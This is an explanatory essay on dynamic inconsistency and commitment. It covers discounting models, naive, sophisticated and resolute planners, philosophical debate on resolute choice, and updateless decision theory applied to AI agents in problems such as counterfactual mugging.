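# Early Commitment in AI Agents: Lessons from Naive and Sophisticated Planners

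## What is dynamic inconsistency, and where does it come from?

An agent is dynamically inconsistent when its best plan at one time is not the plan it wants to follow later. In *Empirical evidence on quasi-hyperbolic discounting*, David Laibson (2010) offers a choice between a 15-minute massage now and a 20-minute massage in an hour, and then between the same two massages a week later. Suppose someone would take the 15-minute massage today but would wait the extra hour for the longer one when both are a week away. She books the longer massage for next week. When the time comes and the shorter one is available immediately, she wants to switch, even though she has learned nothing new about the massages.

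Philosophers call such cases dynamic choice problems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) characterizes them as series of choices that serve a person's concerns badly even though each choice seems well suited to those concerns. An agent that foresees the problem can restrict its later choices in advance. It is far from obvious that it should, because the later self often knows more, and this raises the question of when the earlier, less informed self should prevail.

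The economist Strotz (1956) gave the first formal treatment of dynamic inconsistency in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*. His epigraph is from the Odyssey, where Ulysses, who wants to hear the Sirens and survive, orders his crew to bind him and to tighten the ropes if he begs for release. Strotz argued that a person who is free to reconsider a spending plan will generally not keep to it, even if everything she expected about the future comes true. He acknowledged in a footnote that Samuelson and Hayek had touched on the problem before him, but later economists give Strotz the credit. Laibson (1997), in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting*, calls him the first economist to formalise a theory of commitment.

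### The basic terms

A *policy* is a rule that fixes in advance what an agent does after each thing it might observe. For example, a commuter who knows that snow sometimes closes the road out of her town might decide on Sunday evening to take the train to work on Monday if there is snow on the ground and to drive otherwise. Her *prior* is the set of probabilities she holds before she looks, such as a 30 per cent chance of snow. *Updating* means replacing the prior with probabilities conditional on what she has observed. If she sees snow on Monday morning, her probability of snow rises from 30 to 100 per cent.

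A *commitment* is anything the agent chooses beforehand that removes a later option or makes it less attractive. If she lends her car to a neighbour on Sunday night, she has committed herself to the train. *Flexibility* is the freedom to let a later choice depend on what she has learned since, and she would have kept it by keeping the car. An *ex ante* judgement evaluates a choice from the standpoint before the observations are made. On a dry Monday she may regret lending the car, but the loan may still have been sensible ex ante, given what she believed on Sunday and how much the neighbour needed the car.

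Some commitments are meant to constrain the agent's own later behaviour, and others are meant to influence an audience. In *Intertemporal Choice*, Ericson and Laibson (2018) use the word "commitment" for cases like the smoker who flushes her cigarettes down the toilet, but not for the general who burns the bridge behind her army so that the enemy knows her soldiers cannot retreat. Both give up an option in advance, though, and the general's reason will matter a good deal for any agent whose behaviour others try to forecast.

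### Why some discounters change their minds

The massage case depends on how an agent weighs sooner rewards against later ones. Economists describe this with a discount function, which gives the weight today of a reward *t* periods away. The standard function is exponential, with weight δ^t for some δ between 0 and 1. If δ = 0.9 and each period is a day, a reward tomorrow counts for 90 per cent of its face value and a reward the day after for 81 per cent.

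Exponential discounting never reverses a ranking, and the proof takes two lines. Compare a reward X that is *s* periods away with a reward Y that comes *k* periods after X. The agent prefers X if

δ^s · X > δ^(s+k) · Y.

Dividing both sides by δ^s leaves X > δ^k · Y, which doesn't depend on the distance *s*. The agent therefore ranks the two rewards the same way a year ahead, a day ahead and on the day itself.

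Strotz also proved the converse. If the discount depends only on how far away a date is, a constant rate is the only one under which a person always confirms her earlier plan. He called this the "harmony case". A discount can also depend on the date itself. In Strotz's example, a glass of champagne on 26 September may count for more because the day is close or because it is his birthday. The birthday adds the same weight whenever he makes the plan, so it gives him no reason to change it. Ericson and Laibson point out that, for the same reason, an agent can discount non-exponentially and still be consistent, provided that all its selves agree on the weight of each calendar date.

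Nothing in the idea of rationality singles out δ^t. In *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences*, Miller and Yampolskiy (2019) note that Samuelson, who proposed the form in 1937, stressed how arbitrary its assumptions were. They warn theorists of artificial general intelligence (AGI), who tend to borrow the economists' formula and with it the assumption that a rational machine would stick to its plans. To show how easily that assumption fails, they replace δ^t with the simplest hyperbolic weight, 1/(1+t), where *t* counts days. On Monday, the agent knows that on Tuesday it must choose between 16 that day and 30 on Wednesday. The table shows its valuations and, added for comparison, those of an exponential discounter with δ = 0.5.

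| Weight on a reward *t* days away | Monday's value of the 16 | Monday's value of the 30 | Tuesday's value of the 16 | Tuesday's value of the 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperbolic, 1/(1+t) | 8 | 10 | 16 | 15 |
| Exponential, 0.5^t | 8 | 7.5 | 16 | 15 |

On Monday the hyperbolic agent wants to wait for the 30, but on Tuesday it takes the 16. The exponential agent has exactly the same valuations on Tuesday and also takes the 16, but it wanted to do so all along. The hyperbolic agent is inconsistent because its impatience depends on the day it evaluates the wait, not simply because it is impatient. On Monday, the extra day's wait cuts the weight by a third, from 1/2 to 1/3, while on Tuesday the same wait cuts it by half, from 1 to 1/2.

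The hyperbolic shape has its origin in animal experiments, which Chung and Herrnstein summarised with such a curve in the 1960s; psychologists later found that it fitted people too. It is awkward to calculate with, and Laibson therefore adopted a simpler form that Phelps and Pollak had devised in 1968 to describe how one generation cares about the next. He called it quasi-hyperbolic. Most economists now write it with two parameters, β and δ:

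U_t = u_t + β(δ·u_(t+1) + δ²·u_(t+2) + δ³·u_(t+3) + …).

Here u_t is the pleasure or pain of period *t*, and U_t is the value the agent assigns to the whole stream in that period. The factor β applies an extra discount, known as *present bias*, to everything after the current period. When β = 1, the formula reduces to exponential discounting. When β is below 1, the agent discounts the day after tomorrow relative to tomorrow by a factor of δ while both are in the future, but by the smaller factor βδ once tomorrow arrives.

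Ericson and Laibson illustrate this with exercise, which costs effort *c* immediately and brings a health benefit *b* later. If c = 6, b = 8, β = 0.5 and, for simplicity, δ = 1, exercising today is worth −6 + 0.5 · 8 = −2, so the agent doesn't exercise. Exercising tomorrow is worth 0.5 · (−6 + 8) = 1, so the agent would like to commit to it. But when tomorrow comes, exercising that day will again be worth −2. Economists call planners who foresee this sophisticated and those who don't naive. According to Ericson and Laibson, β is well below 1 and δ is close to 1 in typical estimates, so most of the discounting occurs between now and later.

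### Three sources of disagreement

Shifting preferences of this kind are only one reason an agent may later disagree with its earlier plan. It may also disagree because it has new information, or because other parties respond to what they expect it to do. The argument for keeping to the earlier plan is different in each case.

When an agent's preferences shift over time, most people side with the earlier self. The Monday agent and the Tuesday agent know the same facts, and the Tuesday agent changes its mind only because one of the rewards has come within reach. Strotz gave a more exact reason. He trusted a person to divide her spending between 1960 and 1970 when both were some years away, but not when one of the dates was the present. On this view, a self has authority because it is distant from both rewards, as the earlier self usually is. An earlier self can lack that distance, as when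 a man signs away his future income for a treat this afternoon, and few people would consider him wiser than his later self.

Some economists question even the presumption that the preferences a person holds well in advance should prevail. Ericson and Laibson avoid the term "present bias" for the general phenomenon because calling it a bias assumes that the behaviour is a mistake. Strotz compared a person over time to a family of brothers who take turns controlling an estate, each with his own favourites, and asked which date's preferences should govern. He thought the ethical questions "basically unanswered if not unanswerable".

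When new information arrives, the later self has seen which possibility is actual, while the earlier self had only the prior. This difference does not by itself create conflict between them. Groneck, Ludwig and Zimper (2024), in *Who saves more, the naive or the sophisticated agent?*, cite the standard result that an agent who maximises expected utility and updates by Bayes' rule is dynamically consistent. The ex ante value of a policy is a sum with one term for each possible observation: the probability of the observation times the expected utility of what the agent would then do. The agent maximises the sum by maximising each term, which is also what it would do after updating. For example, a commuter who plans on Sunday to take the train if it snows still wants to take it when the snow comes.

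This argument fails when the terms are not independent, that is, when what the agent would do after one observation affects how well it does after another. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems in the theory of agents that are part of the world they reason about, describes a card game with this structure. Alice draws a card that is high or low with equal chance, and she may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability *p* that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. If she holds a low card, showing it reduces her loss to zero, so she wants to show it. But Bob understands how she thinks, so if she shows every low card, he knows that a hidden card is high. She then loses a dollar whenever she draws a high card, which averages to 50 cents per game. If she hides every card, Bob can only say one half, and she loses 25 cents each time.

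Before the draw, then, Alice would commit to hiding her card. Once she sees a low card, she would rather break the commitment, since giving up the 25 cents would protect her only if she held the high card. Agent foundations researchers call an agent *updateless* if it keeps to the earlier policy anyway. Alice's later self has better information and is neither tempted nor confused, so the argument for overruling it has to rest on what the policy achieves across both cards.

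An agent's own attitude to risk can link the possibilities in the same way, even without Bob. The players in *Variance strikes back* (2025) have preferences of the mean-variance type, so they care about the spread of their outcomes as well as the average. Suppose such an agent values a gamble at its mean minus twice its variance. A coin toss will give it 10 on heads, and a choice between 10 and 12 on tails. Planning to take the 12 gives a mean of 11 and a variance of 1, for a value of 9. Planning to take the 10 guarantees 10, so the agent plans to do that. But if the coin lands tails, the outcome no longer varies whichever option the agent takes, so it prefers the 12.

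A planner's earlier and later selves can disagree because of what other people expect, even when its goals stay fixed and nobody learns anything unforeseen. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, give the example of a flood plain where, all things considered, nobody should build. Once houses are there, the government's best choice is to protect them with dams and levees. People know this, so they build. If the government could bind itself to leave the plain unprotected, they wouldn't. Patents involve a similar problem. Once an invention exists, the public gains most by letting everyone copy it, but inventors who expected that would have invented less.

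Kydland and Prescott's main example is inflation. In the model they use, unemployment falls below its natural rate only when inflation is higher than people expected, which tempts a government to inflate once expectations have settled. The public foresees this and raises its expectations, so the country ends up with high inflation and no less unemployment. The problem arises because the later policymaker acts after the public has formed its expectations and can no longer influence them. They insist that short-sightedness is not the cause, since their policymaker weighs the entire future at every step.

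So in these cases the earlier self has an opportunity that the later self has lost, but it is no wiser or better informed and can still make mistakes. For example, the St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* describes a "no bailout, period" rule that would prevent a government from helping families whose homes stood by a river that had seldom flooded before.

AI systems may be especially exposed to this last kind of conflict because others can read their code. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes a trading program and a blackmailer who can predict it perfectly. He has a virus that will cost both of them at least $150 million unless the program pays him $100 million within a day. Once he has released the virus, the program loses less by paying. But he releases it only if he is quite sure the program will pay, so a program that would refuse never receives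 the demand.

A forecast of the agent's choice can create dynamic inconsistency even when it is imperfect. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor puts $1,000,000 into a closed box if it expects the agent to take only that box, and nothing if it expects the agent to also take an open box containing $1,000. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, analyse a predictor that is right 75 per cent of the time. A policy of taking only the closed box then yields $750,000 on average, against $251,000 for taking both. But when the agent chooses, the closed box is already full or empty, so taking both brings $1,000 more either way.

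A further difficulty is how early the earlier self must commit. Cooper and colleagues note that the predictor might base its forecast on the agent's DNA at birth. An agent that considers only the effects of its choices would then see no gain in committing itself after birth, because it could no longer affect the forecast.

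## How do naive, sophisticated and resolute planners behave?

Someone likes to stream an episode of a TV show during her afternoon coffee break. When the break starts, she most wants to watch one episode and then go back to work. She would rather watch none than two, because after two the work wouldn't get done. Once the first episode is over, however, she would rather watch another than stop, and after the second she wishes she had stopped at one. The philosopher Johanna Thoma (2017) uses this case in *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality* to examine whether resisting temptation is rational. The case also shows how the main types of planner differ.

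A *naive planner* picks the plan that looks best now, carries out the first step, and then picks again from scratch, disregarding what it decided before (Hu and Zhou, 2024, *From Time-inconsistency to Time-consistency for Optimal Stopping Problems*). Each time, it expects to follow through. In the coffee break, it starts the first episode intending to stop after it, and then watches the second. Huang, Nguyen-Huu and Zhou (2019), in *General Stopping Behaviors of Naïve and Non-Committed Sophisticated Agents*, give the example of a gambler who plans to leave the casino once he has won $1,000 but keeps playing after he wins it.

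A *sophisticated planner* reasons backwards. It works out what it will choose at the last decision, takes that choice as given when it considers the decision before, and repeats this until it reaches the present. Strotz described this planner alongside the naive one, and the economist Robert Pollak discussed both in 1968. In the coffee break, the sophisticated planner predicts that if it watches one episode, it will watch a second. It therefore chooses between none and two, and it watches none, even though at every moment it would prefer one episode to none.

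A sophisticated planner who wants to watch only one episode could do better with a commitment device, such as an app that locks the screen after the first. Huang and colleagues treat a planner who can bind itself as a separate, *pre-committed* type, which solves the problem once at the start and prevents its later selves from changing the plan. Without the app, the viewer can avoid the second episode only by skipping the first as well, which Thoma describes as a costly kind of precommitment. A naive planner wouldn't pay for the app, because it expects to stop after one episode anyway.

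A *resolute planner* also chooses its favourite plan at the start, but then carries it out without an app or anyone to enforce it. It watches one episode and stops. The philosopher Edward McClennen, in the *Connections* chapter of *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), calls resolute choice a "pragmatically defensible solution" to the inconsistency of agents who do not maximise expected utility. One such agent is the mean-variance agent from the previous section, who plans to take 10 on tails and then wants the 12.

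### A chore and a treat

How much these differences matter depends on the task. *Doing It Now or Later* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 1999) illustrates this with two examples, in which the same person faces first a chore and then a treat. The chore is a report that she has to write on one of the next four Saturdays, missing that day's film. The films get better every week, so the loss from missing one is 3, 5, 8 or 13 on the four Saturdays in turn. The report's benefit comes later, at work, and is the same whenever she writes it, so it doesn't affect which Saturday she prefers. Each Saturday she can write the report or wait, but she must write it on the fourth if she hasn't already. Her β is 1/2 and her δ is 1, so she counts today's losses in full and halves all later ones.

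A consistent planner, with β = 1, writes the report on the first Saturday and misses only the worst film. The naive planner compares a cost of 3 now with 2.5, half of next week's cost of 5, and goes to the cinema. A week later she compares 5 with 4 and goes again, and on the third Saturday she compares 8 with 6.5 and does the same. Each time she believes she will write the report the following week. On the fourth Saturday she has to write it, and she misses the film worth 13.

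The sophisticated planner reasons backward from the last Saturday. She can see that on the third Saturday she would put the report off, because giving up 8 that day would feel worse than giving up 13 later, which would feel like 6.5. Waiting on the second Saturday would therefore also mean giving up 13 in the end, which feels like 6.5 from there, so she would rather give up 5 and write the report that day. On the first Saturday, she knows she will write it a week later. Giving up 5 then feels like 2.5, which is less than the 3 she would give up now, so she sees the first film and writes the report on the second Saturday.

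For the treat, she has a coupon for one film and no money for any others. The values 3, 5, 8 and 13 are now pleasures that she enjoys on the day. The consistent planner waits for the film worth 13. The naive planner intends to do the same, and she waits through the first two Saturdays because the 13 feels like 6.5, which is more than 3 or 5. On the third Saturday she uses the coupon, because that day's film is worth 8 and the 13 still feels like 6.5.

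The sophisticated planner knows that she would take the 8 on the third Saturday. On the second, she would therefore compare 5 now with 4, half of that 8, and take the 5. She knows this too, so on the first Saturday she compares 3 with 2.5 and uses her coupon on the worst film of the month.

A binding promise would change this. O'Donoghue and Rabin note that on the first Saturday she would gladly commit herself to either of the last two films. She would most like the film worth 13, so a free commitment device would get it for her, and so would being resolute. Neither would change when she writes the report, because she already writes it on the second Saturday, the date she likes best when looking ahead from the first.

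| Planner | Chore: Saturday and cost | Treat: Saturday and reward |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent (β = 1) | 1st, 3 | 4th, 13 |
| Naive | 4th, 13 | 3rd, 8 |
| Sophisticated, no device | 2nd, 5 | 1st, 3 |
| Sophisticated with a free device, or resolute | 2nd, 5 | 4th, 13 |

A resolute planner still has a present bias when she makes her plan, so she delays the chore by a week. Resoluteness keeps her from changing the plan later, but it doesn't correct the bias that shaped it.

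### When self-knowledge helps and when it hurts

O'Donoghue and Rabin explain the reversal by how expecting to misbehave later changes the harm done by misbehaving now. With the chore, a planner who expects to procrastinate next week sees that a delay today will leave her much worse off, while with the treat, a planner who expects to give in next week sees little point in holding out today. O'Donoghue and Rabin suggest that self-knowledge should help a smoker who keeps planning to quit tomorrow, but could harm someone who is sure she will get addicted eventually and concludes that she may as well start. They believe self-knowledge helps more often than it hurts, though they know of no general principle that guarantees it.

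Self-knowledge can make a planner behave as if she had the opposite bias. In another of their examples, a student must write a paper on Friday night, Saturday or Sunday. The paper is worth 12 if she writes it on Friday and 18 on either other day, and the televised sport she would miss is worth 3 on Friday, 8 on Saturday and 13 on Sunday. Saturday is best, with a surplus of 10, compared with 9 on Friday and 5 on Sunday. But with β = 1/2, she predicts that on Saturday she would put the paper off until Sunday. She therefore writes it on Friday, earlier than a planner with no bias would. O'Donoghue and Rabin call this "preemptive overcontrol".

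Such defences can be wasteful. Suppose a sophisticated planner with β = 1/2 can do an activity in one of three periods. Doing it in the first has a cost of 1 and no reward, doing it in the second has an immediate reward of 5 and a delayed cost of 8, and doing it in the third has a reward of 1 and no cost. The third period is the best, but she does it in the first because she knows that she would otherwise do it in the second for the immediate reward.

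However, the sophisticated planner can do better when she must take two rewards instead of one. If the rewards in three periods are 6, 11 and 21 and she may take only one, she takes the 6. If she must take two, with at most one per period, she skips the 6, because after taking it she would choose the 11 as her second reward. Skipping the 6 works as a commitment device, since she must then take both the 11 and the 21. The naive planner takes the 6 and the 11, and does worse.

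O'Donoghue and Rabin show that even a mild present bias can cause large losses. They measure losses from a long-run standpoint that gives all periods equal weight, and they assume that no single cost or reward exceeds X. For chores, the sophisticated planner never loses more than X(1−β)/β compared with a consistent one. This limit is about a ninth of X at β = 0.9 and approaches zero as β approaches 1. The naive planner can lose almost 2X for any β below 1, because she may make the same small mistake many times, always expecting it to be the last.

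With treats, the sophisticated planner instead does worse than the naive one. The naive planner makes one mistake, when she finally gives in. The sophisticated planner expects to give in at the end, so she gives in one step earlier, and the same reasoning repeats back to the start. O'Donoghue and Rabin compare this with the unravelling of cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma that two players repeat a known number of times. They grant that a little uncertainty about one's later behaviour might slow the unravelling, as it does between two players, but doubt it would remove the problem.

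Naive planners would plausibly learn from experience. Hu and Zhou model this by letting a planner face the same problem repeatedly. In each round, the planner assumes that from the next step on it will act as it did in the previous round. They prove that it becomes sophisticated after a finite number of rounds, and in their gambling examples its strategy improves along the way.

Applying their procedure to the four Saturdays gives more mixed results. With the treat, the planner's reward falls from 8 to 5 and then to 3 as it learns about its own behavior. With the chore, its cost drops from 13 to 3 after one round and then rises to 5. The intermediate planner does best on the chore because it is too pessimistic about its future behavior. It remembers having put the report off until the end, expects to do so again, and so writes it immediately.

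### Misjudging one's own bias

Most planners probably fall between naive and sophisticated. *Choice and Procrastination* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 2000) models a person who is partly aware of her self-control problem and chooses from a menu of tasks. This *partially naive planner* plans as if her later selves will have a β of β̂, which is higher than her true β but below 1. A sophisticated planner has β̂ = β, and a naive one has β̂ = 1. Partial naivety can lead her to pass over a good task that she would have completed for a better one that she never does, so an additional option can leave her worse off.

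Partial self-knowledge can help a planner as much as full self-knowledge, or not at all. In the report example, suppose the true β is 0.5. A planner who believes her β is 0.6 correctly predicts that she would put the report off on the third Saturday, since 0.6 · 13 = 7.8 is less than 8. She therefore writes it on the second, as a fully sophisticated planner does. A planner who believes her β is 0.7 predicts that she would write it on the third Saturday, since 0.7 · 13 = 9.1 is more than 8. She then waits every week and misses the 13, as a naive planner does.

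Kleinberg, Oren and Raghavan (2016), in *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias*, asked how bad such errors can get in any task. They represent a task as a network of points joined by one-way links, each requiring some effort, and the agent must travel from a start to a goal. The link it is about to take feels *b* times as much effort as it is, where *b* = 1/β, so an agent with β = 1/2 has *b* = 2. A chore with a deadline is a simple network in which the agent at each point can go straight to the goal or move on to the next day.

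Their main result is that a sophisticated agent's total cost is never more than *b* times that of the best route, however large the network. The proof works backwards from the goal. Suppose the bound holds for every point the agent could reach next. If the agent takes the first link of the best route, that link feels *b* times as costly as it is, and the rest of the trip will cost at most *b* times the remainder of the best route. The whole trip therefore feels at most *b* times as costly as the best route. The agent takes a different link only if that feels at least as good, and the true cost can't be higher than the felt cost because the agent exaggerates the cost of the next link.

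The naive agent has no comparable protection, and its losses can grow exponentially with the size of the network. Consider a chore that costs 1 today and becomes 1.9 times as costly with each day of delay, with a deadline in ten days. An agent with *b* = 2 perceives today's cost as doubled, so doing the chore tomorrow always seems slightly less costly. A naive agent therefore waits until the deadline, when the cost is about 613. A sophisticated agent predicts that it would delay again tomorrow, so it does the chore today.

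This comparison is of worst cases, and a naive agent can still do better than a sophisticated one in a particular task. Suppose that an agent with *b* = 2 can either pay 100 today and finish the job for 1 tomorrow or 1.9 the day after, or pay nothing today and 201.8 later. The naive agent pays the 100, intending to finish tomorrow, but then delays and spends 101.9 in total. The sophisticated agent foresees the delay, so it values the first route at 201.9 (2 × 100 + 1.9). It therefore chooses the second and pays 201.8, almost twice as much as the naive agent. Kleinberg and colleagues show that the ratio of the sophisticated agent's cost to the naive agent's can be arbitrarily close to *b*.

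An agent between naive and sophisticated misjudges its own bias, and its losses depend on the direction of the error. Let *b* be the agent's true bias and *b′* the bias it believes it has. If the agent is pessimistic, with *b′* above *b*, its cost is never more than *b′* times the best cost. If it is even slightly optimistic, its losses grow exponentially in some tasks, as a fully naive agent's do. For example, take the chore whose cost grows by a factor of 1.9 each day. An agent with a true bias of 2 that believes its bias is 1.8 waits each day because 2 is greater than 1.9, and it expects to act tomorrow because 1.8 is less than 1.9. It ends up with a cost of 613, even though its estimate of its bias is nearly right. Kleinberg and colleagues note that most people seem to err on the optimistic side.

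So for an agent that faces costs and is unsure of its own bias, overestimating that bias is safer than underestimating it. The bound does not carry over to rewards, where an agent can lose by being too suspicious of itself. If a reward is worth 1 today and grows by a factor of 1.9 per day for ten days, the sophisticated agent with *b* = 2 takes the 1 immediately, while the naive agent waits until the ninth day and gets about 323. In general, a naive agent always collects at least 1/*b* of the best available reward, while a sophisticated one may collect an exponentially small fraction of it.

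The network model also showed that a larger prize can stop a sophisticated agent from starting a project, an effect that Kleinberg and colleagues had not found in earlier work. Suppose that a project takes an initial effort of 3, after which the agent can finish it with an effort of 3 the next day or 5 on the last day. With *b* = 2 and a prize of 9, the agent knows that it would give up on the last day, when the 5 would feel like 10. It would therefore finish the day before, so the whole project feels like 6 + 3 = 9 and is just worth starting. If the prize is 10, finishing on the last day becomes acceptable, so the agent predicts that it would wait until then. The project now feels like 6 + 5 = 11, and the agent doesn't start. With a prize of 11, it does.

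Kleinberg and colleagues model a commitment device as the deletion of links from the network, much as a deadline removes the option of finishing later. They prove that deleting an arbitrarily small fixed fraction of the links is enough to reduce the sophisticated agent's shortfall in reward tasks from exponential to polynomial. In the four-film example, the planner needs to delete only one option. If she can make it impossible to see the third film, she no longer expects to give in on the third Saturday, so she holds out on the first two and gets the 13.

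### Correct predictions that end badly

In all these examples, the trouble begins with a present bias. *Identities as Schelling Fences for Embedded Agents* (2026), an essay from the AI safety research programme MATS, describes an agent that has no such bias and still does badly. It treats the agent as a series of momentary selves. Each self sees what its predecessors did, chooses one action, and has beliefs about how its successors will respond. The selves share the goal of maximising the discounted total of rewards over time. The essay calls the agent *locally rational* if no self could raise the expected total by changing its own action alone.

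Such an agent can get stuck. Suppose, for illustration, that it chooses every day between actions worth 0, 1 and 3, and discounts by a factor of 0.9 per day. It has always chosen the 1, and every self knows that if any self chooses something else, all later selves will choose the 0 forever. Continuing with the 1 is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, or 10 in total, while switching to the 3 would bring 3 today and nothing afterwards. Each self therefore does best by choosing the 1, and predicts its successors correctly, even though the total would be 30 if they all chose the 3.

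The essay gives the human example of Dean, who thinks of himself as hard-working and stays up late every night. He would get more done if he slept, but he doesn't believe he would use the rest to work hard the next day, so he keeps his streak of late nights going. Predicting its own behavior correctly is of little help to such an agent, because the prediction sustains the pattern it predicts. Similarly, in Ainslie's theory of willpower, a person who has often given in expects to give in again, and so doesn't think it worth resisting now.

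Agents like this would probably not stay stuck. The punishment is a threat that the later selves have no reason to carry out. Suppose one self chose the 3. Its successor would gain nothing by choosing the 0, because the later selves would choose the 0 in any case, so it might as well take another 3. Game theorists usually exclude such threats by requiring that every player's choice be best after any history, including histories that never occur. The essay accepts this difficulty and calls its agent "obtusely dumb", but points out that people sometimes carry out punishments even when this hurts them.

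The essay proposes a shared identity as the way out. On this account, a recovering alcoholic doesn't calculate how one drink would change her forecast of later drinks. She sees herself as sober and expects her later selves to stay sober too. The essay's title compares this to a Schelling fence, a conspicuous boundary that different parties can keep to without negotiating. The essay conjectures, but does not prove, that such an identity could replace the forecasts. The example does establish that an agent's self-predictions can be accurate at every step and still not determine which of several patterns it will fall into.

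### Why should the later self obey?

A resolute planner would escape most of these traps if it made a good plan, but philosophers disagree about whether an agent can rationally be resolute. When the first episode ends, the viewer wants to watch another. Her only reason to stop is a plan she made earlier and now thinks is worse than the alternative. Following it would let the "dead hand of the past" govern her, a phrase Thoma uses to explain why many philosophers judge an action by the preferences the agent has when she acts.

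McClennen's reply, as Thoma reconstructs it from his later work, is that resoluteness benefits the later self too. The right comparison is with sophistication, under which the viewer would have watched nothing. At every moment, including the moment of temptation, she prefers one episode to none. Resoluteness therefore leaves each of her successive selves at least as well off as sophistication would, so they all have reason to cooperate, as two people do when both gain from a bargain.

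David Gauthier, another defender of keeping to resolutions, starts from a bargain between two farmers. One farmer's field is ready to harvest now, and the other's will be ready later. The first would like to promise to help later in return for help now, but if he always does what he prefers at the time, he won't repay the favour, and his neighbour, who knows this, won't help him. Both do better if the first farmer instead keeps an assurance whenever keeping it leaves him better off than if he had never given it. Under the same rule, the viewer should stop after one episode, because even then she prefers stopping to the empty break she would have had without her resolution.

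Thoma objects that the farmer's preferences stay the same throughout and so provide a fixed standard for judging his rule, while the viewer's standard changes with her preferences. When she is tempted, the best rule by her preferences at that moment is one that lets her watch the second episode. Gauthier pointed out in later work that she may still want to resist similar temptations on other days. Thoma answers that she would then most prefer a rule with an exception for today, and that such an exception is consistent with pursuing her own ends.

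Thoma also doesn't accept that the viewer's successive selves have made a bargain. If they are separate agents, the later one never promised anything. She is like a farmer who comes back from a break to find that a neighbour has harvested the rest of his field unasked. If they are the same agent, she has changed her mind about the terms, and holding her to them would be as odd as insisting on helping a neighbour who no longer wants help. McClennen needs the selves to be close enough that the later one regards the resolution as her own, but not so close that her new preferences replace the old ones, and Thoma can't see how both could be true.

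Thoma herself suggests that preferences can misrepresent what a person cares about. If the viewer wanted to get her work done all along and briefly lost sight of that, stopping serves her real aims and needs no special theory of resolutions to justify it. But the earlier preference isn't always the more accurate one. Thoma cites a woman who resolves, after careful thought, to give birth without an epidural and then asks for one during labour. Her later preference may well better reflect what she cares about, and resoluteness would then hold her to a mistaken resolution.

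This seems right for changes of preference, and it means a resolute planner needs some reason to trust the self who made the plan. Thoma's argument about shifting standards doesn't apply when the agent's goals stay fixed and others respond to a forecast of its behaviour, as with the farmers. But McClennen's reply is also limited here, because it works only if every later self does at least as well as it would under sophistication. Alice's card game doesn't meet this condition. Once she holds a low card, she is worse off for having resolved to hide it, so she can't justify the resolution as a bargain that benefits all her later selves. An updateless agent can't either, since it is in effect a resolute planner that sticks to its policy when it gets new information.

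## How does an updateless agent bind itself to its earlier beliefs?

Researchers usually test updatelessness on counterfactual mugging, a problem where keeping to the earlier policy means giving money away. In the version in Martín Soto's *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024), an honest stranger tosses a fair coin. On heads, he asks the agent for $100 and gives nothing in return. On tails, he works out whether the agent would have paid on heads and, if so, gives it $1,000. The agent knows these rules in advance, and they play only once.

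Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 · (−100) + 0.5 · 1,000 = $450, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. If someone offered the agent a binding contract to pay on heads, it should sign. But once the coin has landed heads, the $1,000 is out of reach and paying just costs $100. The agent has learned only how the coin landed, and its goals and understanding of the game haven't changed.

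The stranger doesn't have to predict the agent perfectly. If he is right with probability *q*, a policy of paying is worth −50 + 500*q* and a policy of refusing is worth 500(1 − *q*), so paying is the better policy whenever *q* is above 0.55.

### Two rules for choosing

Let E stand for an expected value under the agent's prior and *u* for its utility. An updating agent that has observed *o* chooses the act *a* that maximises

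E[u | o, a].

An updateless agent chooses the policy π that maximises

E[u | π],

and after observing *o* it performs the act that π assigns to *o*.

On heads, the updating agent compares −100 with 0 and refuses, while the updateless agent compares 450 with 0 and pays. The two rules agree in the case of the commuter who takes the train if it snows. They differ here for the same reason as in Alice's card game: what the agent would do on heads determines its payoff on tails.

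An updateless agent still uses what it sees. Wei Dai (2009), who proposed the rule in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, illustrates this with an urn of five red and five white balls. The balls are drawn one at a time, and before each draw a program that has watched the earlier ones states a probability that the next ball is red. It earns a logarithmic score for accuracy. The program never revises the probabilities it gave the possible draw orders at the start. It chooses the policy with the best average score across all those orders, which is to state the share of red balls among those left (5/10 at the start, 4/9 after one red ball). A Bayesian who updated after every draw would give the same answers.

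The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky made a similar point in a comment on Soto's post. He wrote that for an updateless agent, learning means reacting to new information as its past self would have wanted, so it never needs to stay ignorant. Soto agreed, but replied that the agent must still use its prior to decide which acts should depend on which information, and that agents with different priors will decide this differently.

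Dai's original rule had the agent choose each act separately, treating the rest of its policy as uncertain. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) show in *Understanding Trust* how this can go wrong. An agent must press a red or a green button on two occasions. After the first press, the experimenter erases the agent's memory of it and tells the agent that this is the second occasion. The agent gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks it is more than two-thirds likely to press red on the other occasion, the expected value of red is more than $3.33 and that of green is less, so it presses red. It may do this both times and get stuck, like the agent in the previous section that always chose the 1. An agent using Dai's revised rule, given above, compares whole policies and presses green both times.

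### Which planner pays?

The planner types from economics apply here. An updating agent is naive if, before the toss, it intends to pay and doesn't foresee that it will refuse on heads. If it does foresee this, it is sophisticated and will look for a way to bind itself, such as posting a bond or rewriting its own code. Before the toss, it should be willing to spend up to $450 on such a device. The updateless agent is resolute and pays without one.

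| Planner | Rule | Before the toss | On heads | Ex ante value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Updating | Intends to pay | Refuses | $0 |
| Sophisticated, no device | Updating | Expects to refuse | Refuses | $0 |
| Sophisticated with a device | Updating until it binds itself | Commits to paying | Pays | $450 minus the cost of the device |
| Resolute | Updateless | Needs no device | Pays | $450 |

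Soto's post used "dynamic instability" for cases where an agent wants to commit to paying but refuses on heads. In the comments, Sylvester Kollin objected that a sophisticated planner refuses too, yet philosophers count it as dynamically consistent because it never adopts a plan that it later drops. Dai suggested asking instead whether an agent that could switch to any decision theory would keep its own. The sophisticated planner would not, since before the toss it would turn itself into an agent that pays. Kollin pointed out that philosophers already call the property this tests for *self-recommendation*.

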